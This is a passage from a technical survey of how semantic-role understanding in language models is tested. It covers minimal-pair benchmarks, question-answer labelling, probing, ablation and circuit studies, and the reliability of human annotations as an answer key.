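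Li and colleagues used the foils to test embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Programs such as search engines compare these vectors to measure how similar two texts are. Each test item has three sentences: an original ("The snake bites the tiger"), a paraphrase ("A tiger is being bitten by a serpent") and a foil ("The tiger bites the snake"). The model passes if it rates the original as more similar to the paraphrase than to the foil. A model that mostly compared words would fail, because the foil has exactly the same words as the original and the paraphrase shares few of them.

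The originals and paraphrases came from two existing collections. In one, the paraphrases stay close to the originals, with an average word similarity of 0.9. In the other, ChatGPT wrote freer paraphrases, with an average of 0.4, which makes the items harder. The filter kept only foils that it classified as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence, which left 13,193 foils across the two collections.

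Two people then read 200 of the surviving pairs. They judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, but that the foil was less fluent than the original in 34% to 45%. They were asked whether the meaning differed but not how, so the first figure does not show that each foil differs only in the intended way.

The strict filter also affects the mix of items. Negations make up 37% to 40% of the surviving foils and broader terms only 5% to 8%. Broader terms are probably rare because a sentence like "The big animal bit the child" follows from the original instead of contradicting it. A broader term can still make a true sentence false, as when "Penguins can't fly" becomes "Birds can't fly".

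### The same edits in more than 275 languages

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, extended Sentence Smith to other languages without needing a parser for any of them. ALEE, short for Any-Language Evaluation of Embeddings, uses collections of English texts with human translations and edits only the English side. One example uses Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland:

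- English original: "The doctor believes the treatment works"
- English foil: "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works"
- Translation of the original: "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna"

The embedding model compares the Sursilvan sentence with both English sentences and passes if it rates the original English sentence as more similar. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets it gets right. Random guessing would score 50%.

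ALEE drops the removal edit and keeps the other four. The filter checks whether the original implies the foil and vice versa. It rejects the foil if both hold, or if it puts the probability of either above 80%. The second rule works against the broader-term edit, because a sentence about a penguin normally implies the same sentence about a bird. Michail and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but found that this setting let through the fewest bad foils. Of 1,012 English sentences in the FLORES-200 collection, only 216 yielded an accepted foil with a broader term, against 334 with swapped roles and 558 with a negation.

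When the input is a paragraph, the program edits one sentence at a time, starting with the first, and stops once a foil passes the filter both on its own and within the paragraph.

Michail and colleagues read 200 pairs from each of their three collections. They judged 99% to 100% to be valid minimal pairs and 96% to 98% to be grammatical. Some valid pairs have nonsensical foils, though. One original sentence describes a team looking for an effect that tidal forces would cause between the dark matter of two galaxies. Its role-swapped foil describes a tide that looks at effects and "the team forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". Michail and colleagues count the pair as valid because the meaning has changed, but it is a poor test of roles. The foil also drops the second galaxy and adds an event of darkening, so a model could reject it without noticing who does what.

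The table averages the published results of 17 embedding models, with each collection's languages weighted equally.

| Edit | FLORES-200 (200 languages) | WMT24++ (61 languages) | BOUQuET (275 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 84% | 84% | 77% |
| Role swap | 79% | 81% | 71% |
| Antonym | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Broader term | 79% | 83% | 71% |

Negation was the easiest edit in all three collections, though by only about one point on WMT24++. The other three edits were similar in difficulty, and their order changed between collections. Negation usually adds a word such as *not*, while a role swap can leave every word in place.

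The pattern does not hold for every model. LaBSE, which Google trained to match sentences with their translations, was one of the two best models overall and scored 82% to 92%. On BOUQuET, negation was its weakest category, at 81%, against 85% for broader terms. The other leading model, the large instruction-following version of Multilingual E5, scored 84% to 91% and did best on negation everywhere. Bigger models were not better, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding with 8 billion parameters ranked sixth, behind models with fewer than 600 million.

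A low score in a language may mostly reflect the model's poor grasp of that language rather than its handling of negation or roles. Accuracy rose with the amount of text in that language in a widely used training corpus, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. Multilingual E5 averaged 90% on WMT24++ but 78% on Sutsilvan, a Romansh variety with about 1,000 speakers. A model that cannot read the Sutsilvan sentence has no basis for choosing between the two English ones, whichever edit separates them. Accuracy on BOUQuET was also 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although the foil changes only one sentence of the paragraph.

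ALEE is therefore most informative about roles and negation when researchers compare edits within a language rather than comparing languages. Its results are not direct evidence about chat models, which produce text and are not designed to give one vector per sentence.

### FrameBench and the situations behind a verb

*FrameBench* tests whether chat models recognize that one verb can describe different situations, with an answer key drawn from FrameNet. In "He left the bank after talking with a friend", he walks out of a building. In "He left the bank at the age of sixty", he gives up his job, and a reader infers that the bank employed him. FrameNet assigns these two uses of *left* to different frames, its term for kinds of situation.

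Yano and Sasano, who made the benchmark, turned FrameNet into items as follows:

1. They took a verb that FrameNet lists under at least two frames and picked two of those frames.
2. They gave GPT-5 the names, definitions, main roles and example sentences of both frames. GPT-5 wrote a question and two sentences that were as alike as possible, of which only one fits the question.
3. GPT-5 wrote a second pair for the same question, this time without having to keep the sentences alike.
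4. Three native speakers answered the items and judged how natural the sentences were. An item stayed in the main set if at least two of them answered correctly and at least two found it acceptable.

This left 599 items in English and 500 in Japanese, which has its own FrameNet. A native speaker also revised the Japanese sentences, which had come out less natural.

The model reads the question and a pair of sentences, then chooses "first", "second", "both" or "neither". Exactly one sentence is always right, and "both" and "neither" are included to reduce lucky guesses. Each pair appears in both orders, with five versions of the prompt.

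Yano and Sasano tested closed models from OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families with reasoning switched on and off. They also gave the models a task closer to annotation. The model read a FrameNet sentence and the names and definitions of two frames, then chose the frame that fitted or answered that neither did. The last column of the table gives these scores.

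| Model | FrameBench, English | FrameBench, Japanese | Choosing the frame by name, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, reasoning | 98.6 | 99.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion, reasoning | 98.6 | 97.3 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion, no reasoning | 96.1 | 83.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion, reasoning | 95.5 | 89.9 | 81.0 |
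| Qwen3.5, 4 billion, no reasoning | 81.1 | 56.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion, reasoning | 33.3 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Human annotators | 96.3 | 94.9 | not tested |

The strongest models scored higher than the human annotators. The human score is probably too high, because the same annotators' answers decided which items to keep. Reasoning helped every open model in the English comparison except the smallest.

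GPT-5 scored 99.1 when the question was in plain English and 84.0 when it had to pick the frame by name, although both tasks draw on the same verbs and frames. This fits the idea that tests using a scheme's labels underestimate what a model can do. But some of the 15-point gap may come from harder sentences or debatable frame labels, because the naming task uses sentences from real texts, while GPT-5 wrote the FrameBench sentences and the native speakers removed the doubtful ones.

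Small models often chose the wrong sentence, and many preferred whichever came first. For example, the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and no reasoning was right 91% of the time when the correct sentence was first and 71% when it was second. Strong models made few errors, mostly by accepting both sentences, and almost never chose the wrong one. The pairs written to look alike were slightly harder than the others for all the models and for people.

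Even the largest Gemma and Qwen models missed an item that asks in which sentence the speaker gets hurt. In one, the speaker grazes the wall with a knee, and in the other, the speaker grazes a knee on the wall. Only the second describes an injury, but the models chose both. They also chose both when asked which sentence describes a ceremonial rite. In one, people christen a boat with champagne, and in the other, they christen it the *Sea Breeze*. FrameNet treats the second as giving a name, but a reader could reasonably imagine a ceremony in both, so the models' answer is weak evidence of a misunderstanding.

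GPT-5 wrote the items and was also one of the models tested. To check whether this affected the results, Yano and Sasano had Gemini 3.1 Pro write another 100 English items from the same verbs and frames. Models scored slightly higher on items from their own family, with 100.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.9 for GPT-5, but the ranking of models barely changed.

Several models score above 98 on FrameBench, so it can no longer separate the strongest ones in English. It also tests only the choice between situations. Its sentences are written using the frame's roles, but it has no questions about those roles, such as who left and what they left.

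### Asking who did what

QA-SRL comes closer to testing roles themselves, because its annotations already consist of questions and answers in English. Raghav and Jana (2025), in *Are LLMs Good for Semantic Role Labeling via Question Answering?*, used a collection with more than 64,000 sentences and 250,000 question-answer pairs. A model received a sentence, a verb and a question, and had to copy every correct answer from the sentence. For "As we test our ideas, we may come up with more questions", one question is who might come up with something, and the answer is "we".

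They tested five models, first without examples and then with three. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 45.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.9 | 45.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 34.9 | 39.6 |

These scores are surprisingly low for simple questions about a single sentence. A program trained on the collection had found 77.6% of the answers, and human annotators matched each other exactly 83.1% of the time. Much of the gap comes from the scoring, which requires exactly the right words. For example, a model was asked what was raised in "Cody makes an observation that raises a question" and got no credit for answering "question", because the answer key has "a question".

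Raghav and Jana sorted 100 wrong answers by hand. In 44, the model had marked too many or too few words, and 16 broke the required format. In the other 40, it chose the wrong phrase. For example, when asked what develops something in "the area eventually develops bare spots", a model confused the roles and answered "bare spots" instead of "the area". If the 100 errors are typical, fewer than half of the failures concern meaning.

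The collection's conventions can also make a correct answer look incomplete. For the question about bare spots, the key lists both "the area" and "area", and a model must give every listed answer to get full credit. Gemini's answers were right 69% of the time but covered only 48% of the answers in the key. Although the questions are in English, a model still has to guess how the annotators marked their answers.

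Producing the questions is harder than answering them. Davidov and colleagues gave GPT-4o two examples per type of predicate and had it write both questions and answers for sentences in Hebrew, Russian and French. It found the right participants fairly well, with F1 scores of 63 to 68, but the scores fell to between 38 and 47 when its questions also had to match the annotators' in meaning. That measure is strict, as the researchers judged about half of the questions acceptable in a sample of 50 Hebrew mismatches from all the models' output.

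### Minimal pairs from other kinds of annotation

The same method works with annotations of grammar. MultiBLiMP is a set of minimal pairs for 101 languages. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how MultiBLiMP's makers took sentences from treebanks, which are collections with a grammatical tree for each sentence, and used tables of word forms to replace a form that agrees with its subject with one that does not. An English pair of this kind would be "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so it needs no instructions. To cover so many languages, MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, and no native speakers checked its 2,056 Romanian pairs. Popa and colleagues wrote a Romanian test that covers 50 phenomena. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, scored 82% on its hand-written items, against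 96% on the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) builds minimal pairs from Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS), which, like AMR, records predicates and their arguments. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld parsed simplified English sentences into MRS and used computer grammars to express the same meanings in 96 invented languages, which differ in word order and in how they mark subjects and objects. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language. For each test pair, they generated a correct sentence and broke one rule, for example by giving the verb the wrong ending in a phrase like "reading a book". The models preferred the correct sentence in 88.4% of pairs. They made almost no errors on the word order of simple clauses, but they chose the right ending for the agent inside phrases like "John's destruction of the city" only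 69% of the time. The models cannot have memorised the benchmark, because Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld controlled all their training text. However, results on invented languages are weak evidence about the abilities of large commercial models, and some of the "broken" sentences were grammatical under another analysis.

### Bad items and shortcuts

None of these tests requires knowledge of labels such as ARG2, so a model cannot fail for lack of it. Their drawbacks depend on how much of each item a program produced. White and colleagues started from human judgements and needed only a template. Sentence Smith and ALEE rely on a parser, a generator and a filter, each of which can introduce errors.

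The filter is good at catching foils that still mean the same as the original, but it doesn't check whether the intended edit is what makes a foil differ. If the parser attaches a phrase to the wrong word, as AMRBart did in about a third of the GrAPES items on prepositional phrases, the foil will contain that error as well as the intended edit. The test uses the original sentence unchanged but a generated foil, so any roughness from parsing or generation appears only in the foil. Such items can have little effect on an overall score, but a score for role swaps is meaningful only if role swaps are what separate the sentences. One remedy would be to generate a sentence from the unedited graph too and compare the foil with that.

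Errors add up when each program works on the output of the one before. Davidov and colleagues built training data for Hebrew, Russian and French by translating sentences into English, running an English question-answer parser, and carrying the results back to the original language. When people checked the output, 47% to 61% of the question-answer pairs were fully correct. Most of the errors came from the English parser, and few came from carrying its output back.

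A model can answer even a correct item without the ability the item is meant to test. In the pronoun pairs by White and colleagues, one hypothesis ends with the pie dying. A model can reject it because pies don't die, without resolving the pronoun. Oba and Sugawara (2026) note in *CxMP* that, on inference items, models tend to answer that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words, and to give a negative answer when a sentence contains a negation.

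They built their own test from templates based on grammatical theory, not from annotations, but annotation-based tests could adopt its safeguard against shortcuts. A model reads a sentence such as "Emma bought Lisa a gift" and must assign a higher probability to "The one who received the gift is Lisa" than to "The one who received the gift is Emma". Either woman could plausibly receive a gift, so general knowledge doesn't help. A second version swaps the names, which exposes a model that always picks the first or last name. People chose the intended answer for 97% of the items they checked.

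Small models trained on as much text as a child might hear scored close to chance. GPT-5 interpreted most of the sentence types correctly, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters failed on some of them. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the familiar words with invented ones, the models' scores dropped substantially, but people could still work out the meaning from the form of the sentence.

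## Looking for semantic roles inside the model

Even a plain-English question can produce a misleading score, because a model may correctly identify who bit whom and still include an extra word in its answer. Researchers can instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. Annotations are useful here too, because they specify what to look for.

### How a probe works

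A language model represents each word as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and updates it in a series of steps called layers. At the start, the vector for *dog* is the same in every sentence. After a few layers it also reflects other words in the sentence, so it differs between "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog". A probe tests whether that difference records who did the biting:

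1. The researcher runs annotated sentences through the model and saves the vectors.
2. For each predicate and participant, such as *bit* and *the dog*, the researcher pairs the saved vectors with the gold label, here ARG0.
3. A small classifier, the probe, learns to predict the label from the vectors. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change.
4. The researcher tests the probe on new sentences and compares its score with a control, such as the same probe trained on vectors from before the first layer.

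The model never has to know what ARG0 means, because only the probe learns the labels.

### Edge probing and Holmes

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) applied this method to eight kinds of annotation, including the role labels in OntoNotes. They called it edge probing because it treats each label as an edge between two phrases. The probe receives only the vectors for those phrases, for example *eat* and *strawberry ice cream*, so it can get information about the rest of the sentence only through them.

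The team probed four models of the time, and the table gives F1 scores for two of them, ELMo and the larger version of BERT. In the "words alone" control, the probe gets vectors that do not depend on the sentence.

| What the probe predicts | ELMo, words alone | ELMo, in context | BERT, words alone | BERT, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered arguments | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Modifiers, such as cause and negation | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
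| Proto-role properties, news text | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-role properties, web text | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Pronouns that need world knowledge | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |

A probe can often guess a semantic role from the words alone. Given only the phrases *bite* and *the dog*, it can guess that the dog is the biter. Context adds 18 or 19 points for numbered arguments but only 1 to 6 for proto-role properties, such as whether a participant was aware of the event. Tenney and colleagues point out that numbered arguments follow grammar closely, and conclude that the models encode grammar better than meaning.

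The scores are not comparable with those of role-labelling systems, because the probe receives the correct phrases and only has to name the role.

Holmes, a benchmark that Waldis and colleagues published in 2024, turned probing into a broad diagnostic test. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) used a streamlined version, FlashHolmes, to compare small and compressed models. It reports that FlashHolmes has nearly 200 probing datasets for 66 linguistic tasks. The tasks fall into five groups: morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. The scores show what a probe can read from a model's vectors. The semantics group includes semantic role labelling along with tasks such as natural language inference, so its score does not isolate roles.

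### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, and a flexible one might learn the answers from little more than the identity of each word. A high score would then reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 tags. To build a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so *dog* might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. The tags have nothing to do with English, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for vectors from ELMo's first layer:

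| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighs and adds up the numbers in the vector) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units also memorises meaningless tags well. Accuracy can also mislead when researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

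The edge probe also has a hidden layer, so the objection applies to it too. The words-alone control partly addresses this. With BERT's context-free vectors, the same probe, with the same capacity to memorise, reached only 76 on numbered arguments, so the remaining 18 points depend on what BERT's layers added. Some of that gain may not depend on training. Tenney and colleagues found that a version of ELMo with random weights above the word level also beat the words-alone control, although the trained weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's total improvement.

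*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for being unlike real language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe.

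*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which Holmes adopted. It measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the vectors, so a probe that has to memorise the labels scores badly and no separate control is needed. Control tasks are still used, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

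### Sentences with reversible roles

In most ordinary sentences, the roles are easy to guess. For *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent. They studied BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion), all without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

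The first experiment used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with four variants:

| Variant | Who saves whom | Grammar and words |
|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | passive, same nouns and verb |
| The author saved the lawyer. | reversed | active, same nouns and verb |
| The attorney rescued the writer. | same | active, near-synonyms |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | reversed | passive, near-synonyms |

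For each sentence, the team took one vector to represent it, usually the one at the final full stop, and measured how similar the vectors were. If roles had the most influence on similarity, the passive sentence's vector would be closer to the original's than the reversed sentence's vector would be.

In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive sentence was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where an estimated 77% to 91% of sentence sets showed it. In contrast, 117 people who rated pairs for similarity judged the passive sentence much more similar to the original than the reversed one.

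This result shows that roles have little influence on the overall vector, but the vector may still encode them. It also reflects vocabulary, grammar and much else. Reversing the nouns keeps the same words, while the passive adds *was* and *by*. The human raters were also asked to judge similarity, whereas the models were not prompted to compare the sentences.

The second experiment tested whether any part of the vector held role information. The team wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". A linear classifier decided whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient or had the two swapped. The team trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, so a shortcut such as looking for *by* would not work on the test sentences.

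In most layers, the classifier was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, reached about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to nearly 100% depending on which structures were left out of training. As a rough human comparison, 70% of people rated pairs with matching roles as more similar, without being told to pay attention to roles.

Denning and colleagues also examined BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words. They gave the same kind of classifier each head's attention weights between the verb and the nouns. The classifier did well with several heads and best with head 5 in layer 11, where it answered correctly 79% of the time. With that head, its accuracy stayed between 78% and 80% however much the grammar of the two sentences differed.

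In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most structures, whether or not the giver was the subject. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews earlier evidence for specialised heads, much of which concerns grammatical relations. A head that follows roles across different grammatical structures is stronger evidence that a model represents meaning. The team ran this test only on BERT because the other three models cannot attend to later words, which the test required. They did not test whether BERT relies on this head when it predicts words.

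Denning's weak results for sentence vectors are compatible with the high edge-probing scores. Tenney and colleagues read the vectors of the predicate and the participant, while Denning and colleagues mostly read one vector for the whole sentence. A model could record a role in the word vectors without representing it strongly in the sentence vector. The edge probe could also exploit plausible pairings such as dogs and biting, which the reversible sentences rule out.

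### Models trained from scratch

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much role information a model acquires just by learning to predict the next word. They trained four models on about 103 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of Wikipedia text, then tested them with QA-SRL. Each model received a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and a probe predicted the first and last words of the answer. They scored the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers with F1.

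| Condition | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a probe | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pre-trained model, frozen, with a probe | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Pre-trained model, fully fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

The parameter counts exclude the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. Pre-training on Wikipedia appears to add 12 to 19 points, roughly half the gap between an untrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

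However, the word embeddings of the frozen models were still trained along with the probe. Griffiths and Musolesi allowed this because the input separated question and sentence with a special marker that had not appeared in that role during pre-training. In the largest model, the embeddings have about 23 million trainable parameters, against about 1,500 in the probe. This revives the objection that the score came from training on the task rather than from pre-training.

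The untrained baseline had trainable embeddings too, so they cannot explain the whole gap by themselves. But pre-trained layers might make better use of adjusted embeddings than random layers do. Griffiths and Musolesi checked this by freezing every embedding except the marker's:

| Condition | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
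| Pre-trained | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Difference | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

The gap shrank to three or four points in the two larger models and disappeared in the two smaller ones, so most of the original advantage depended on adjusting the embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that a single trainable marker may be too narrow a channel for the smallest models. Separate probes on the fully frozen layers scored between 10 and 26. During pre-training, probes on later layers scored about ten points above those on the embeddings. These checks suggest that pre-training puts some role information into the layers, but much less than the first table implies.

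### Switching off neurons

Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that information is present in the model, which might never use it. Researchers test for use by disabling part of the model and measuring what gets worse, a method called ablation.

Griffiths and Musolesi first looked for neurons associated with particular roles. QA-SRL has no PropBank labels, so they used an automatic labeller trained on OntoNotes, which makes errors. They then picked up to 20 neurons per layer whose activity best separated the roles, set their weights to zero, fine-tuned the model and scored it on questions about each role. The table shows the change in F1 points.

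| Neurons removed | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Removing the agent neurons lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the large ones. Griffiths and Musolesi take the improvement as a sign that these neurons interfere with others in larger models. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores were very low to begin with. The smallest model's score on agents, for example, fell from 2.9 to zero.

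Their replication on existing models is more reliable, with five runs per model and randomly chosen neurons as a control. Removing agent neurons lowered the score of GPT-2 Small by 9.4 points and that of GPT-2 Medium by 0.8. In the Pythia family, the drop shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to 1.5 at 160 million, and there was no clear effect at 410 million. Removing random neurons changed almost nothing, so the smaller models use the agent neurons to answer questions about agents. The replication did not reproduce the large improvement. Removing time neurons, which mattered at every size in the first experiment, had no clear effect in GPT-2 Small.

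Griffiths and Musolesi argue that larger models spread information about agents over more neurons. This may be true, but the method could also produce part of the pattern, because its limit of 20 neurons is about 4% of a layer in the smallest of their own models and less than 1% in the largest. They also disabled whole components one at a time, and found that the number needed to account for 80% of the effect on agents rose from 2.3 of 4 (58%) in the smallest model to 21.3 of 48 (44%) in GPT-2 Medium. Because the share falls, this is weak evidence that the information becomes more spread out.

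### Circuits for individual roles

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) looks for role circuits in three Pythia models, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and in a Llama model with 1 billion. It uses minimal pairs in which a few words signal the role of the next noun. For example, the expected next word is *office*, a goal, after "The courier delivered the package to the" and *truck*, an instrument, after "The courier delivered the package with the".

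They kept only the pairs in which a model completed both sentences correctly. For each connection in the model, they estimated how much the correct prediction would be affected by replacing the connection's signal with its signal from the other sentence. They kept the 200 connections with the largest effects as the circuit.

In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the measured effect for each role reported in detail. That figure appears to be a share of the circuit's effect, and the circuit had only 31 to 36 components by the end of training. It does not show that 20 components account for 90% of how the whole model processes a role.

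To test whether the circuits mattered, the team ran the model with only a given circuit's connections active. During training, the results rose and fell sharply for some roles, while the circuits' structure changed gradually. The circuit for beneficiaries (the person for whom someone does something) never met the team's threshold for being indispensable. A model can therefore contain a well-formed circuit without depending on it, just as a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

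The eight roles in the study are beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. The study leaves out agent and patient, so the circuits do not explain how a model distinguishes who did something from who it was done to. Prepositions such as *to* and *with* also give strong clues about the next word, and a circuit might respond to those clues without representing a role. The team partly addressed this by rewording the location and instrument prompts, which left the results largely unchanged. A circuit that handled a sentence with no preposition, like "The window broke", would be better evidence of an abstract role.

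*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a review, notes that a well-known circuit for predicting indirect objects breaks when the grammar of the sentence changes slightly. No one seems to have published a study of circuits for agents and patients in models as large as those behind current chatbots.

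## How far the expert annotations can be trusted as an answer key

Prompted annotation, plain-English questions and probes all take their correct answers from human annotators. If the annotators disagreed about a sentence, made a mistake or left something out, a model's score reflects that as well as the model's ability.

### How closely annotators agree

PropBank's agreement figures for English verbs come from a 2017 paper that Bonn and colleagues cite. Two annotators gave a verb identical annotations 84.8% of the time, or 88.3% if differences in modifier type don't count. For example, in "The paper presented at a 2020 ACL", where ACL is a conference, one annotator might label the last phrase as a time and another as a place, and either label would be reasonable. Disagreements over modifier type account for only about a quarter of the total. The rest concern phrase boundaries, numbered arguments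 or whether a phrase belongs to the verb.

*Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) reports agreement scores for AMR. Four experts annotated 100 news sentences and 80 web sentences, then agreed on a consensus graph for each. Compared with that consensus, the experts' average Smatch scores were 0.83 on news and 0.79 on web text. Newly trained annotators scored 0.71, but that figure compares pairs of them on 382 web sentences.

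Parser developers usually cite the 0.83. Yuen and colleagues, for example, call a parser strong if it scores higher than that. Opitz and Frank rightly call the figure optimistic, because it compares each expert with a consensus that the expert helped to write. In an earlier study by Cai and Knight, four annotators worked on 20 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the published scores average 0.83 against the consensus but only 0.78 between one annotator and another. Practice also helped, raising the average score against the consensus from 0.78 on the first four sentences to 0.87 on the last four.

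Agreement on proto-role labels is harder to establish. Spaulding and colleagues describe two collections. One annotator rated all 9,738 arguments in the newspaper collection, so agreement can't be measured there. In the later collection of web text, two people rated each argument from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean that they put the arguments in the same order. Researchers usually reduce the ratings to yes or no. Agreement on those answers averages a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

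The annotators could also mark a property as inapplicable to a participant, and earlier researchers counted those answers as "no". GPT-4o's F1 score on the newspaper collection was 61.3 when Spaulding and colleagues did the same, and 81.1 when they left the inapplicable items out.

### Scoring above human agreement

The best AMR parsers score about 0.84, higher than human annotators usually do. The score only measures how closely a parser's graphs resemble one particular set of graphs, most of which were each written by one person, so a higher score doesn't make parsers better annotators than people.

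If two annotators each make 100 yes-or-no decisions, get 90 right and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on about 82 (81 that both got right and one that both got wrong). A system that is always right will match either annotator on 90. A system that has learned to copy one annotator, mistakes included, will match that annotator on all 100 but be right on only 90. Scored against that annotator's labels, both systems exceed human agreement, and the one that copies mistakes scores higher.

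AMR parsers are well placed to learn such habits, since they train on more than 55,000 graphs from the same project that produced the test set. That fits Opitz and Frank's finding that an annotator rejected over a third of the graphs from two parsers that scored at the human level, although the sample favoured hard sentences.

Comparisons with people also have to use the same task. GPT-4o's 94% accuracy at choosing PropBank roles is not directly comparable to the annotators' 84.8%. GPT-4o was scored one role at a time, on phrases that researchers had already marked, while the annotators' figure requires every phrase and label for a verb to match. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would get all the roles right for a verb with three arguments about 83% of the time, even with the phrases supplied.

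### Mistakes in the key

*Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) reports a large re-check of the name annotations in OntoNotes, a collection that also supplies many PropBank labels. The re-check corrected close to 10% of the sentences in each of the training, development and test sets. Some names had no label, and others had the wrong type or boundaries. Names and semantic roles are annotated separately, so the rate doesn't carry over to PropBank, but it shows that a widely used collection can contain many errors years after its release.

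Such errors distort results most when models are strong. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, those items could explain most of the four points that a strong system loses, but at most three of the 30 points that a weak one loses. *CoNLL#* (2024) examined which names the best models still got wrong in CoNLL-03, another collection with labelled names, and found that some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the gold annotation. Three corrected versions of the test set already existed, but they differed from one another, so *CoNLL#* had to reconcile them before analysing the models' errors.

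One way to look for errors in meaning graphs is to search for patterns that should never occur, as *Graph Querying for Semantic Annotations* (2022) does. A search of AMR's dictionary of annotated examples found an annotation of New Orleans that lacked its Wikipedia link. Another search covered 10,715 English sentences in the Parallel Meaning Bank, which uses a different scheme, and apparently looked for one participant with two roles in the same event. Of the 20 matches, 15 were correct, in sentences with words like *himself*. The other five were errors, including "He was seduced by Tom" and "Betty killed her mother". Five errors in that many sentences is very few, but the query could find only one kind of mistake.

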